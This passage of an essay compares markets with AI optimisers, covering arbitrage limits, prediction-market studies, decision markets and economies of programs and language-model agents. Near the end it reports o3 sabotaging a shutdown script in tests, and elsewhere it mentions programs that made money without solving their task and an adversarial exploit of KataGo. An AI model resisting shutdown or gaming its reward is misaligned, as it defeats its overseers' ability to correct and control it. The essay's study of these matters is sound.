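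His example of a wrong but inexploitable price comes from a town called Boomville, where 10,000 houses are for sale. Some 20,000 people believe that house prices can only go up, while 10,000 hedge fund managers expect the local oil business to collapse and prices to fall. The optimists bid against one another until half of them give up. The managers can refuse to buy, but this hardly affects the price when there are two optimists for every house. If these were shares, the managers could sell them short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and buying one back later to return to the lender. Nobody can do this with a house. The price is predictably too high, but only people who already own a house in Boomville can profit from knowing this. If a house were too cheap, any of the managers could buy it, so the town should have many overpriced houses and few bargains.

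Adequacy is about opportunities to do good. A medical system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it has already taken every obvious opportunity to do so. Suppose researchers take on any project that will earn them enough citations, and funders pay for any project that will bring them enough prestige. A cheap treatment that would bring neither citations nor prestige will go untested, however many lives it would save. One altruistic researcher can't change this, because she still needs a grant. Nobody can make an easy profit from this system, yet it fails to do what most people want from it. So a market with no exploitable errors might still be a poor optimiser when judged by its outcomes.

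### Palm and 3Com

The clearest cases of inconsistent prices involve two ways of buying the same thing. In March 2000, the network equipment company 3Com sold the public 5% of its handheld computer subsidiary, Palm. It planned to give its shareholders the rest by the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share.

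Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, report that Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, which meant that a 3Com share should have cost at least $145, but 3Com closed at $81.81. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with more than $10 a share in cash and securities, was worth minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion. Newspapers explained the anomaly the next day, but it lasted for more than two months.

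To profit from the mispricing, an investor had to buy 3Com shares and sell Palm shares short. Few investors could find Palm shares to borrow, and those who did paid heavily. Lamont and Thaler examined 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000, and in six of them the prices clearly implied a negative value for the rest of the parent company. On paper, buying the parents and shorting the subsidiaries earned about 10% a month, but they caution that hardly anyone could have made these trades. The difficulty of short selling doesn't explain why people paid $95 for a Palm share when 3Com shares offered more of Palm for less money. Lamont and Thaler conclude that those buyers were irrational or badly informed.

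In *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024) dispute that the prices were wrong. Owners of traded Palm shares could lend them to short sellers, at fees of up to 60% a year, but 3Com couldn't lend the shares it still held. In their example, a traded share costs $100, of which $28 is the value of a year's lending fees, so a share held by 3Com is worth $72. There was also a risk that 3Com would cancel the handover.

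This explains only part of the gap. If the rest of 3Com was worth only $10 a share, 3Com's price implied a value of about $47 for each Palm share inside the company, half the price of a traded one. Fees of 60% a year until December would account for 45% of Palm's price. But the fees in Cherkes and colleagues' data were about 25% a year from mid-April to early May, and only later rose to about 50%. Doubts about the handover would have to explain much of the rest. Cherkes and colleagues also accept that somebody had to hold Palm shares without lending them out, which made sense only for investors who seriously doubted that the handover would happen. They disagree with Lamont and Thaler about whether the prices were correct, but both sides think outsiders had no easy way to make money from them.

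### When arbitrageurs run out of money

Arbitrage can also fail when short selling is easy, because a gap between prices may widen before it closes. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagine two identical contracts for German government bonds, one priced at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and deposits 6,500 marks with the exchanges as security. If the prices meet, he makes 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, he immediately owes the exchange another 5,000. If he can't raise the money, he has to close his position at a loss, although he was right about the prices.

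Most arbitrageurs invest other people's money, which makes this worse. Their clients often don't understand the trades, so after a loss they may reasonably wonder whether the arbitrageur is any good. In a simple version of Shleifer and Vishny's model, there is one unit of an asset that will eventually turn out to be worth 100. Nervous traders will spend only 80 on it, and arbitrageurs invest 10, so the price is 90. Then the nervous traders become more pessimistic and will spend only 60. If the arbitrageurs keep their holding, the price falls to 67.5 and they lose a quarter of their money. If their clients withdraw everything, the arbitrageurs have to sell, and the price falls to 60. Anyone who bought at that price would make a profit of two thirds, but the arbitrageurs who know this have no money left to invest.

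Arbitrage is therefore weakest when prices are furthest from their true values. In the betting market described earlier, Dana gained influence because money flowed to whoever had forecast well. Clients of arbitrageurs also judge by past results, but they withdraw money from those whose trades would soon have proved correct.

### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Arbitrage is easier to measure in betting contracts because the payout for each outcome is known in advance. On the prediction market Polymarket, a "yes" contract pays $1 if something happens and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. Anyone who can buy one of each for less than $1 in total is guaranteed a profit. So is anyone who can buy a yes contract on every candidate in an election for less than $1 in total.

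Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched for these profits in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They grouped each account's trades into short time windows, using the record of 86 million bids, and compared what the account had paid for a set of contracts with what the set was guaranteed to pay out. They also used a language model to look for logical links between markets, such as one on who would win an election and another on the margin of victory. The model classed 1,576 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections as linked. A separate program narrowed these to 374, and 13 of those passed a manual check.

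| What the trader did | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Bought yes and no on one question for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
| Sold yes and no on one question for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
| Bought yes on all the outcomes of an event | $11.1 million |
| Bought no on all the outcomes of an event | $17.3 million |
| Sold yes or no on all the outcomes of an event | $0.6 million |
| Traded across linked markets | $0.1 million |

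Saguillo and colleagues estimate the total at $39.6 million. The ten most successful accounts made about a fifth of it, and the top account made $2 million in around 4,000 transactions.

Much of this probably wasn't arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues grouped together trades made within about half an hour (they say an hour, but the 950 blockchain blocks they used take about two seconds each). Suppose someone buys a yes contract for 40 cents, good news raises its price to 55 cents, and she then buys a no contract for 45 cents within the same half hour. She has locked in a profit of 15 cents, because one of the two contracts will pay $1. The method counts this as arbitrage even if the yes and no prices added up to $1 the whole time. It also counts trades that leave out unlikely outcomes, in which case the profit isn't guaranteed.

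Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied stricter criteria to the same period and found only $291,424. They counted a trade only if someone assembled a complete set within ten minutes, or bought contracts and converted them through a Polymarket facility within about ten seconds. They left out trades on a single question, because Polymarket treats an offer to buy yes at 60 cents as an offer to sell no at 40. In a week of data from May 2026, they found only 20 mismatches between the lists of yes and no offers, all apparently glitches in the data feed. They say the two studies measured different things. The larger estimate is about 1% of the more than $3.7 billion that Polymarket traders exchanged around the 2024 elections, and the smaller one is less than 0.01%.

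Some inconsistent prices survive because Polymarket's conversion facility works in only one direction. Suppose an election has three candidates, A, B and C. A no contract on A and another on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as a dollar plus a yes contract on C. Traders can exchange the two no contracts for the dollar and the yes contract at any time, but they can't do the reverse. In data from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes of inconsistent prices that traders could have exploited immediately only with the reverse exchange, and 36 that they could exploit with the existing one. More than half of the 624 episodes whose duration the researchers studied lasted at least 50 minutes.

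Without the exchange, a trader's money is tied up until the result is known. If she pays 98 cents for a set of contracts that will pay $1 in a year, she earns about 2%, and a savings account might pay more. So it may be sensible to leave such prices alone, even though they violate the arithmetic of probability.

Traders can't exchange contracts between platforms. In 2016, Yudkowsky noticed that a bet on Hillary Clinton cost 60 cents on PredictIt, while a bet on Donald Trump cost 20 cents on Betfair. Together they offered a nearly certain dollar for 80 cents. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, and limited each bet to $850. Without those rules, he argued, other people would already have brought the prices into line. Gebele and Matthes (2026) studied such gaps more generally in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*. They note that mismatches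 between yes and no prices on a single platform are rare, because most platforms price the two together.

### Whether anyone can predict prices

Most professional investors fail to beat the market. S&P Dow Jones Indices found that 65% of actively managed funds investing in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 in 2024, and about 90% did worse over 15 years.

Some of this is arithmetic, as the economist William Sharpe pointed out in 1991. An index fund holds every share in proportion to its total value, so all other investors combined must hold shares in those proportions too. Their average return therefore equals the market's before costs and is lower after costs. This would be true even if prices were badly wrong. The fact that few funds stay ahead of the market for long is better evidence that prices are hard to exploit, because an investor who could spot predictable errors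 should beat the market repeatedly.

Even so, the figures may understate what some managers can predict. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that investors give more money to managers who do well, and that high returns are harder to earn on a larger fund. Money should keep arriving until clients do no better than in an index fund. The figures therefore show that most people can't exploit the market by choosing a fund, even if some managers can predict prices.

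Academics have also published many patterns that appear to predict returns, such as the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of them. Compared with returns in the original researchers' data, trading on these patterns earned 26% less between the end of that data and publication, and 58% less after publication. Flukes in the data could explain at most the first drop. McLean and Pontiff attribute the rest to investors who learned from the research and traded on it. The patterns remained more profitable in shares that are risky or hard to trade, as Shleifer and Vishny's argument would suggest.

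Some shares may pay more because they do badly when people most need money, so the returns that remain aren't necessarily the result of errors. Lamont and Thaler cite the economist Eugene Fama's point that market efficiency can be tested only together with a theory of what returns should be. They chose Palm and 3Com partly because comparing two prices for the same asset requires no such theory.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, describes the general tendency behind McLean and Pontiff's results. A pattern in prices tends to disappear when people notice it, because they trade on it, whereas the Sun will rise tomorrow however many people expect it to. One reader objected that traders who expect a rising price to keep rising will buy, pushing it up further. Another replied that this has to stop once all those traders have bought.

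Events can be predictable even when price changes aren't. One commenter gave the example of a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads nine times in a row. If every degree of bias was equally likely at the start, the chance of heads on the next toss is 10/11, so a contract that pays $1 for heads should cost about 91 cents. After another head, the price for the following toss would rise to 11/12, or about 92 cents. After a tail, it would fall to 10/12, or about 83 cents. Weighted by their probabilities, these two prices average 10/11, so the expected price change is zero even though heads is likely.

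### Why this says little about money pumps

Nearly all of these measurements compare some traders with others. If an account on Polymarket buys a yes and a no for 90 cents in total, it gains 10 cents and the sellers lose 10 cents. This may be a money pump against the sellers, but apart from fees, the contracts pay out exactly what traders have paid in, so traders as a group, including the arbitrageur, are no poorer. Similarly, if some fund managers could reliably outguess everyone else, their clients would gain what other investors lost.

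Anyone looking for a money pump against a whole market would have to decide who belongs to it and track everything its members exchange with outsiders. None of these studies did that. Even if someone looked and found nothing, the market might have no utility function, since Wentworth's committee with vetoes has none and also resists money pumps.

People in a market can also lose money as a group in other ways. Lamont and Thaler point out that companies with inflated share prices attract too much capital. If Palm's share price led investors to pay for factories that nobody needed, they would lose money without anyone else gaining it. Traders may also spend a million dollars on faster computers to take a million dollars from slower traders, which leaves traders as a group a million dollars poorer. Estimates of arbitrage profits and comparisons of funds don't measure either kind of waste.

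### Whether interest rates show what markets expect from AI

A dispute about AI depends on whether traders can profit from correcting a wrong price. *AGI and the EMH* (Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, 2023) argues that markets don't expect transformative AI in the next 30 years. Transformative AI here means AI that either causes human extinction or makes the economy grow explosively. People who expect to be dead or much richer have less reason to save, and lower saving raises interest rates. But real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates were low even for loans of 30 to 50 years.

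A simple example shows how strong the effect could be. Someone with logarithmic utility spends $100 this year, expects to spend $102 next year, and gives next year's utility 99% as much weight as this year's. She is content with this plan if the interest rate is 3%. If she comes to believe there is a 5% chance of everyone dying before next year, the rate must be about 8.5% to keep her from spending more now. If she instead sees a 5% chance that she will have $1,000 to spend next year, the rate must be about 7.9%. Halperin and colleagues conclude that transformative AI is probably a long way off or markets are badly underestimating it.

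Critics reply that markets could easily be wrong about this, because traders can't profit by correcting the mistake. For example, a security that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives is worthless to its owner, who by then will be dead or too rich to care about $100. She could sell it earlier only to someone who hadn't realised this.

A bet on rising interest rates is better because it can pay off while money still matters. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth about $55 at an interest rate of 2% but only $10 at 8%, so a trader who had sold it short would make a large profit if rates jumped. But rates might not jump until tens of millions of savers changed their minds, and that would have to happen early enough for the trader to enjoy the money. On this view, interest rates reflect what savers in general believe more than what the best-informed traders forecast. A commenter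 on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original essay, added that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

Believers have one option that doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind, which is to borrow for 30 years at today's low rates and spend the money now. But banks will lend each of them only so much, and even very rich people can't spend enough to affect interest rates much when the world saves more than a quarter of its income. They are like a homeowner in Boomville, who can sell only her own house at the inflated price.

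The critics' reply is weaker if money will still be worth having after AI transforms the economy. Investors who expect that can buy shares in chip makers and AI companies, as many have done. But this also weakens the original argument, because buying shares is a better way for well-informed investors to bet on AI than trading bonds, so interest rates may not reflect their views.

Real interest rates have since risen. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was about 1.5% when the essay appeared in January 2023 and about 2.5% in the autumn of 2025. Savers might demand an extra percentage point if they expected economic growth to be a point higher, or thought the annual risk of extinction had risen by a point. But rates would also rise if governments borrowed more, or if companies borrowed to build data centres, even if no saver expected a transformation. The essay has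 become an academic paper. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025), Halperin was still discussing why rates might rise.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by studying bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks, whereas the original argument predicts a rise if the releases made investors take transformative AI more seriously. The result is also a problem for the critics, because if yields move noticeably when a new model comes out, some bond traders are probably acting on their views about AI, although a small number of releases can't establish this firmly.

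## Whether a market can choose plans as an AI optimiser does

Even if interest rates gave a perfect forecast of AI's effects, nobody could tell from them what to do about AI. Prices put values on things, but an optimiser also has to choose an action, and it isn't obvious that a market can do that.

### Forecasting well and choosing well

Yudkowsky separates the two abilities in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, written in the mid-2010s for Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI safety. Share prices are epistemically efficient, as already described, because an ordinary investor can't predict their errors. A system is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy serves its own goals at least as well as any you can think of.

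Yudkowsky argues that markets have no counterpart to instrumental efficiency because prices don't select among strategies. Someone with $100 million to spend on getting a design for a thorium reactor could use it to guarantee that anyone can trade in some new market. But nobody knows how to set up the market so that it produces a design, let alone one that no engineer could have improved on in advance. An engineer who thought she had a better design than one chosen by an instrumentally efficient AI should conclude that she had probably overlooked something.

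Companies show how widely the two kinds of efficiency can differ. A share price often jumps when a company dismisses its chief executive, even though traders had known for years that he was bad at his job. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion with him and $11 billion without him, and there is a 10% chance that the board will replace him. The market correctly values the company at $10.1 billion. An investor who owns 1% of the shares would gain $9 million if he left, but she won't campaign to remove him if that would cost her $20 million. Nobody can predict how the price will move on average, even though everyone knows of a better plan for the company.

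Yudkowsky concludes that corporations are not superintelligences. If a company were instrumentally efficient, anyone could get the best reactor that people can imagine by paying the company according to the quality of its design. A commenter on the page replied that the comparison between corporations and AI doesn't require efficiency, because few arguments about the dangers of AI assume a system that is better than people at everything, and the danger doesn't change in any special way at that threshold. The commenter thought it about as reasonable to ask how to align an organisation with human values as to ask the same about an AI. A reply in the thread conceded that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do, but maintained that a sufficiently powerful AI would plausibly be efficient, which would distinguish it from much weaker systems like corporations.

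People who make the comparison tend to use it as the commenter suggested. *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* calls corporations a very weak form of superintelligence on which people could test alignment methods. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* points out that companies pay their executives and board members in stock options, so the people meant to restrain the company profit from whatever raises its share price. This is a problem even if the company chooses its strategies badly. But efficiency does affect how hard the company is to restrain. A regulator can expect a company to overlook some loopholes for years, but couldn't expect that of an instrumentally efficient AI.

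When Yudkowsky wrote the entry, instrumentally efficient systems existed only in very limited domains such as noughts and crosses. Chess programs were far stronger than any human, but a move that looked like a mistake could still be one. They have become much stronger since, but great strength in a game still doesn't guarantee efficiency. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. It found that KataGo could fail to notice when an opponent was slowly surrounding a large ring of its stones. Anyone who knows about this weakness can predict the program's mistake. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit it and won 14 out of 15 games against a leading Go program without a computer's help.

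### Markets that choose between options

A price can settle a decision if somebody promises to act on it. In 1999 Robin Hanson, who invented the market maker described earlier, proposed using "decision markets" to do this. The board in the last example could open two markets in the company's shares. Trades in the first stand only if the chief executive leaves, and trades in the second stand only if he stays. Otherwise the exchange cancels them and returns the money. If the shares trade at $110 in the first market and $100 in the second, the board dismisses him. Hanson has also suggested governing countries this way, with voters choosing how to measure success and markets choosing the policies.

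The prices may mislead the board if its decision reveals information about the company. Suppose that replacing the chief executive always adds $10 to the value of a share. If he stays, a share will be worth $120 if the company is sound and $60 if it is in trouble. If traders expect the board to dismiss him only when it discovers trouble, the shares will trade at $70 in the market that assumes he is dismissed and $120 in the market that assumes he stays. Dismissing him then seems to cost $50 a share. Both prices are accurate forecasts, but the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of dismissing him. The board can avoid this problem by promising to decide from the prices alone, before it learns anything that the traders don't know.

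But if the board goes by the prices alone, traders may profit from misleading it, as Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in 2010. Suppose a company will build one of two reactors, A or B. A contract on each design pays $1 if the reactor works, and the exchange cancels all trades on the design that the company doesn't build. The contract on A costs 80 cents and the one on B costs 70. Dana knows that A does have an 80% chance of working but B has only a 50% chance. If she only sells B, until its price is 50 cents, the company will build A, the exchange will cancel her trades, and she will earn nothing. She does better if she also sells A until its price is 40 cents. The company then builds B, the exchange cancels her sales of A, and she has sold contracts on B for more than they are worth. With Hanson's market maker and *b* = 100, she can expect to make about $9, while the company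 gets a reactor with a 50% chance of working instead of one with an 80% chance.

Dana can mislead the company without losing money because nobody will find out whether A would have worked. But she has to trade last, because a later trader who knew the truth could profit by buying A until its price was back at 80 cents.

Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues showed in 2011 how to remove the temptation. The company must give every option some chance of being chosen, and make the payouts on an option larger the less likely it was to be chosen. For example, the company could build the design with the lower price 1% of the time and multiply its payouts by 100. Dana could then expect the same $9 for correcting the price of B whichever design was the favourite, and pushing A down to 40 cents would cost her about $33 on average. But one time in a hundred, the company would have to build a reactor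 it expected to be worse, and someone would have to cover losses a hundred times as large. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes avoiding the randomness by having forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, in which each gains what the others lose. Hudson proves that the decision-maker can then take the best option.

All these schemes choose from a list that somebody has already written. If a reactor design involves 20 yes-or-no choices, there are more than a million possible designs, and $100 million split evenly among their markets provides less than $100 for each. Hardly anyone would research a design for that, especially when the exchange will almost certainly cancel their trades. A decision market therefore provides a criterion and a rule for selecting the best candidate, but engineers still have to come up with the candidates and narrow them to a short list.

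### Economies of programs

In an artificial market, the designer can let programs generate the candidates too. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed using prices and trade to organise large computer systems. In the 1990s Eric Baum built a learning system on this principle, called the Hayek Machine (Baum, 1999, *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*).

*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version, a collection of small programs that each have some money. At every step they bid for the right to act on the world. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, makes its moves, and collects any resulting reward, along with the next winner's bid. Rich programs create mutated copies of themselves, giving each copy some starting capital in return for a share of its profits.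 The system removes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

The main test used coloured blocks in four stacks. The system had to copy the first stack by moving blocks among the other three, one at a time, and it received a reward only when the copy was complete. Suppose the reward is 100, and one program can finish a half-built copy. That program can afford to bid 90 when a half-built copy appears. Another program, which can build only the first half, can then afford to bid 80 at the start. It pays 80 and later receives 90, so it makes a profit of 10 although it has never encountered a finished stack.

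In the system Baum describes in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, prices do determine which action is taken. The price of using a program comes to estimate the future reward from using it, and the program with the highest estimate acts next. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply because the program that wins each auction owns the entire world until the next one, though the real world couldn't be auctioned this way.

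Starting from random code, the economy learned to solve almost all problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while the competing methods failed on stacks of more than eight. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and solved 15 commercial sliding puzzles. The competing methods dated from the 1990s, so the results don't show how such an economy would compare with modern methods.

Baum and Durdanovic credit their success to a few rules about property. Some program always owned the world, trades were voluntary, and whatever one program paid, another received. When they broke these rules, the system stopped working. The programs found any way to create money without solving the problem. If too much money leaked out, only random programs remained. If the auction chose winners at random, with higher bids only making a win more likely, the economy never solved problems with more than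 six blocks. Programs that pursue profit therefore do what the designer wants only when there is no easier way to make money.

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) uses auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so no program gains by misstating what winning is worth to it. The paper proves, as earlier work had not, that if every program bids the total future reward the system can expect after that program's action, the system acts optimally and no program can gain by bidding differently.

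But second-price auctions break the rule about conserving money. If the two highest bids are 0.8 and 0.5, the previous owner receives 0.8 but the winner pays only 0.5. The winner would pay the same if it bid 5, and that bid would make the previous step look far more valuable than it is. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. Their remedy is to give every program a clone with the same abilities. The clone also bids 0.8, so the winner pays the same 0.8 that the previous owner receives. Clones also prevent stalemates, such as one in which a program that should bid 1 bids 100 and a program that should bid 2 gives up and bids nothing.

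In one experiment, programs had to move along a chain of six positions to reach a reward at the far end, and they learned to do so only with clones. In another, the task was to open a door and walk to a green target. When the reward moved to a blue target, the market adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills. But the programs could already open the door and reach each target, so the market only had to learn when to use each skill. The proof also doesn't show whether untrained programs will ever learn the right bids.

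In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) propose dropping the requirement that one program own everything. They call systems like Baum's "deep" markets and propose "wide" ones, in which the world is divided into separate goods and many programs can work at once, each on the goods it owns. They show that a deep market can perform the same calculation as an ordinary neural network, but their construction gives money only to programs that already contain the network's settings, so it doesn't show that trading would find those settings. They expect markets to have other advantages, such as taking more steps on harder problems, but report no experiments. They assume that something will compute the equilibrium prices, although Chen and colleagues proved that this can be intractable. They concede that trying programs one after another is slower than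 following gradients.

### Markets of language models

Modern language models can plan, write code and state a price, so they are much more capable traders than Baum's programs. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked whether the models can assess their own abilities well enough to take part in a market. Following Hayek, they argue that if each model can predict better than a planner which tasks suit it, an auction can give each task to the cheapest model that can do it.

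Six models estimated their chance of fixing each of 93 real software faults and how many tokens (fragments of text) they would use. Their success rates were all between 75% and 81%, but their average estimates ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 both fixed 80.6% of the faults, though Gemini's average estimate was 92.9% and GPT-5.2's was 63.2%. Gemini estimated that it would use about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000. Some of these errors may be due to the question, which described the task and how the result would be checked, but apparently not the tools the models would have for running tests and revising their work.

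The confidence gap strongly affected which model won simulated auctions. Each model bid just enough to break even, given a $2 penalty for failure. Ignoring running costs, the break-even bid for a model with confidence *p* is 2(1 − *p*)/*p* dollars. That is about 15 cents at Gemini's average confidence and $1.16 at GPT-5.2's. The most the buyer would pay was a random amount up to $1, so Gemini won 85% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5%, although they were equally good at the work.

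These models are therefore not epistemically efficient about themselves, since anyone who has seen their records can predict which way they will err. When Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a summary of its own record on other tasks, the six models' average confidence rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to their actual success rate of 79.0%. Their profits hardly changed, because they still could not predict which tasks they would fail.

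Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a working market on 50 of the tasks. Models bid for each task, and if the winner failed, a different model could make a second attempt.

| Who did the work | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market of six models, first run | 29 |
| Market of six models, repeated | 23 |
| Market in which bidders saw their own records | 28 |
| Six models, with GPT-5.2-pro assigning the tasks | 27 |
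| GPT-5.2 alone, with two attempts | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with better tools | 37 |

The market's first run solved five more tasks than GPT-5.2 working alone, but two runs of the same market differed by six. So these figures can't show whether a market or a planner is better at assigning tasks. They do suggest that this choice matters less than the model's tools, since the same model solved 13 more tasks when it could run tests and revise its work.

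Krishnan compared the two arrangements again in Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*. He wrote 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis, and tried three ways of doing them. A strong model working alone scored 7.2 out of 10 on average and cost $1.69. A market of three models also scored 7.2 and cost $1.34. A planner that split each task among three workers, criticised their answers and revised the result scored 6.7 and cost $5.33.

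The market did best on reasoning, scoring 7.1 against 5.1 for the model alone and 5.2 for the planner. But most of that lead came from one probability problem, which only the market ever solved. With five reasoning tasks, scoring ten instead of zero on one of them raises the average by two points, which could explain the entire lead. The market probably did better on that problem because another model could try after one failed, which a planner could also arrange. In coding, the model working alone did best, because most of the tasks required keeping track of a whole design. The market failed to find a worker in 4 of its 15 coding runs.

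Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *Diagon*, built a market with no central planner. Its 25 agents run on five language models, and each has one of five sets of skills, such as data science or document editing. They receive tasks from a pool of 234, hire one another to do them, and decide how much to pay after seeing the work. A completed task produced 1.58 times as much value, after computing costs, as when the agents did their own tasks. One would expect a gain if agents with different skills can trade. A planner who knew those skills might have done as well or better, but Liu and colleagues didn't test one.

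Buyers in this market often judged their purchases poorly. They recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but what they paid for work in the lower middle of the range had little to do with its quality. Sellers of adequate work received less than the agreed price 14% of the time. When the agents could see which model their partners ran on, they traded mostly with agents running on the same model. When Liu and colleagues strengthened selection by replacing the poorest agents six times as fast, both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply.

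### How markets differ from AI optimisers

In all these experiments, a person decided what counted as success. The Hayek Machine had a goal because Baum paid it for finished stacks. In an ordinary market, the nearest equivalent to a goal is what people will spend money on, so it changes when wealth moves or tastes change. A user can change a language model's goal by typing a new instruction, although training also influences what the model does. Instructing the members of a market is less effective. Liu and colleagues told their agents to be honest or collaborative, but this didn't consistently reduce disputes over payment.

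An AI system can also apply what it has learned in one context to another without anyone trading. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a language model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, it produced "Sacramento". Their method explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the model may often work differently. But a market has no common store of knowledge. In Storkey's example, the engineer's knowledge of bridges and the forecaster's knowledge of rain were combined only because somebody had opened a market in every combination of rain and bridge closures.

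The same study found a modest example of planning. Before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, it activated words that could end the line, such as "rabbit", and then wrote towards one of them. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Planning one line is much simpler than running a project, and Krishnan's planner shows that a strong model can organise other models badly. Still, considering an ending and then choosing steps that lead to it is closer to search, as defined earlier, than the movement of prices is.

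Baum's economy also carried out long sequences of steps, but only because a program could sell a half-built stack. Prices help less when a plan's parts are worthless on their own. Suppose electric cars and charging stations each cost 10 to develop and are worth 30 together. If nobody has developed either, a firm that develops only one loses 10, and no existing price shows that developing both would make a profit of 10. Somebody has to think of developing both, and then either pay for both or contract with another firm. Soares's capable traders would presumably do this, but then they would have made the plan themselves.

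Markets can be very good at taking up new options. A newcomer who bakes cheaper bread needs nobody's permission, just as a new program in the Hayek Machine needed only to outbid the others. This works when whoever introduces the improvement can keep enough of the gain. The investor who wanted a new chief executive couldn't keep enough, because 99% of the gain would have gone to other shareholders. An AI optimiser that compares options by their total value avoids this problem, because which shareholder receives the gain doesn't affect the comparison.

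People who worry about advanced AI expect it to protect itself, because a system can't pursue its goal once it is switched off. The evidence from existing models is mixed. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down in 79 of 100 test runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the behaviour disappeared in their tests when the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task. They attributed it to ambiguous instructions rather than a drive for self-preservation.

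Markets are also hard to shut down, but for another reason. When a government bans trade in a good, a black market often appears because individual buyers and sellers still gain from trading. None of them has to care whether the market survives, and they may even damage it for profit by forming a cartel or lobbying for rules that keep competitors out. Baum's programs did much the same when they found ways to create money. So a market can recover from a disturbance, as Flint's definition requires, without anyone in it trying to protect it.

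### Whether large models belong with markets

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans think it is a mistake to treat an AI system as something that acts for itself, as all these contrasts do. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), they argue that we should class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these summarise information that some people have gathered, losing most of the detail, so that other people can use it. A price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, as Hayek said, and a language model summarises what millions of people have written. On this view, asking what a model wants makes little more sense than asking what a library wants. They think we should instead ask who gains and loses from large models, and what rules might make them work better, as people did with earlier social technologies.

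Bloomberg Law's *What Markets Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with a similar comparison. It describes the US stock market, without naming it at first, as a system that takes in billions of data points, performs simple but opaque operations, and gives answers that are useful and sometimes destructive. According to the essay, critics worry that the system doesn't share our values and may be impossible to control.

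The argument is convincing about where a model's knowledge comes from. It also explains why the same model can be useful to millions of people with different aims, which would be odd if it were mainly pursuing an aim of its own. But a system's behaviour doesn't depend only on where its knowledge came from. A chess player who learned everything from books still searches for a good move. Besides training models to predict what people have written, developers now reward them for completing tasks, then give them tools and leave them to work.

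In MarketBench, when GPT-5.2 had the better tools, it read a fault report, edited the code, ran the tests and tried again if they failed. It generated candidates and checked them against a criterion, though a person had supplied the criterion. The price of tin does neither, and it changes nothing until somebody reads it and decides to use less tin. A market can run without people, as in Diagon, but only because other agents make the decisions instead.
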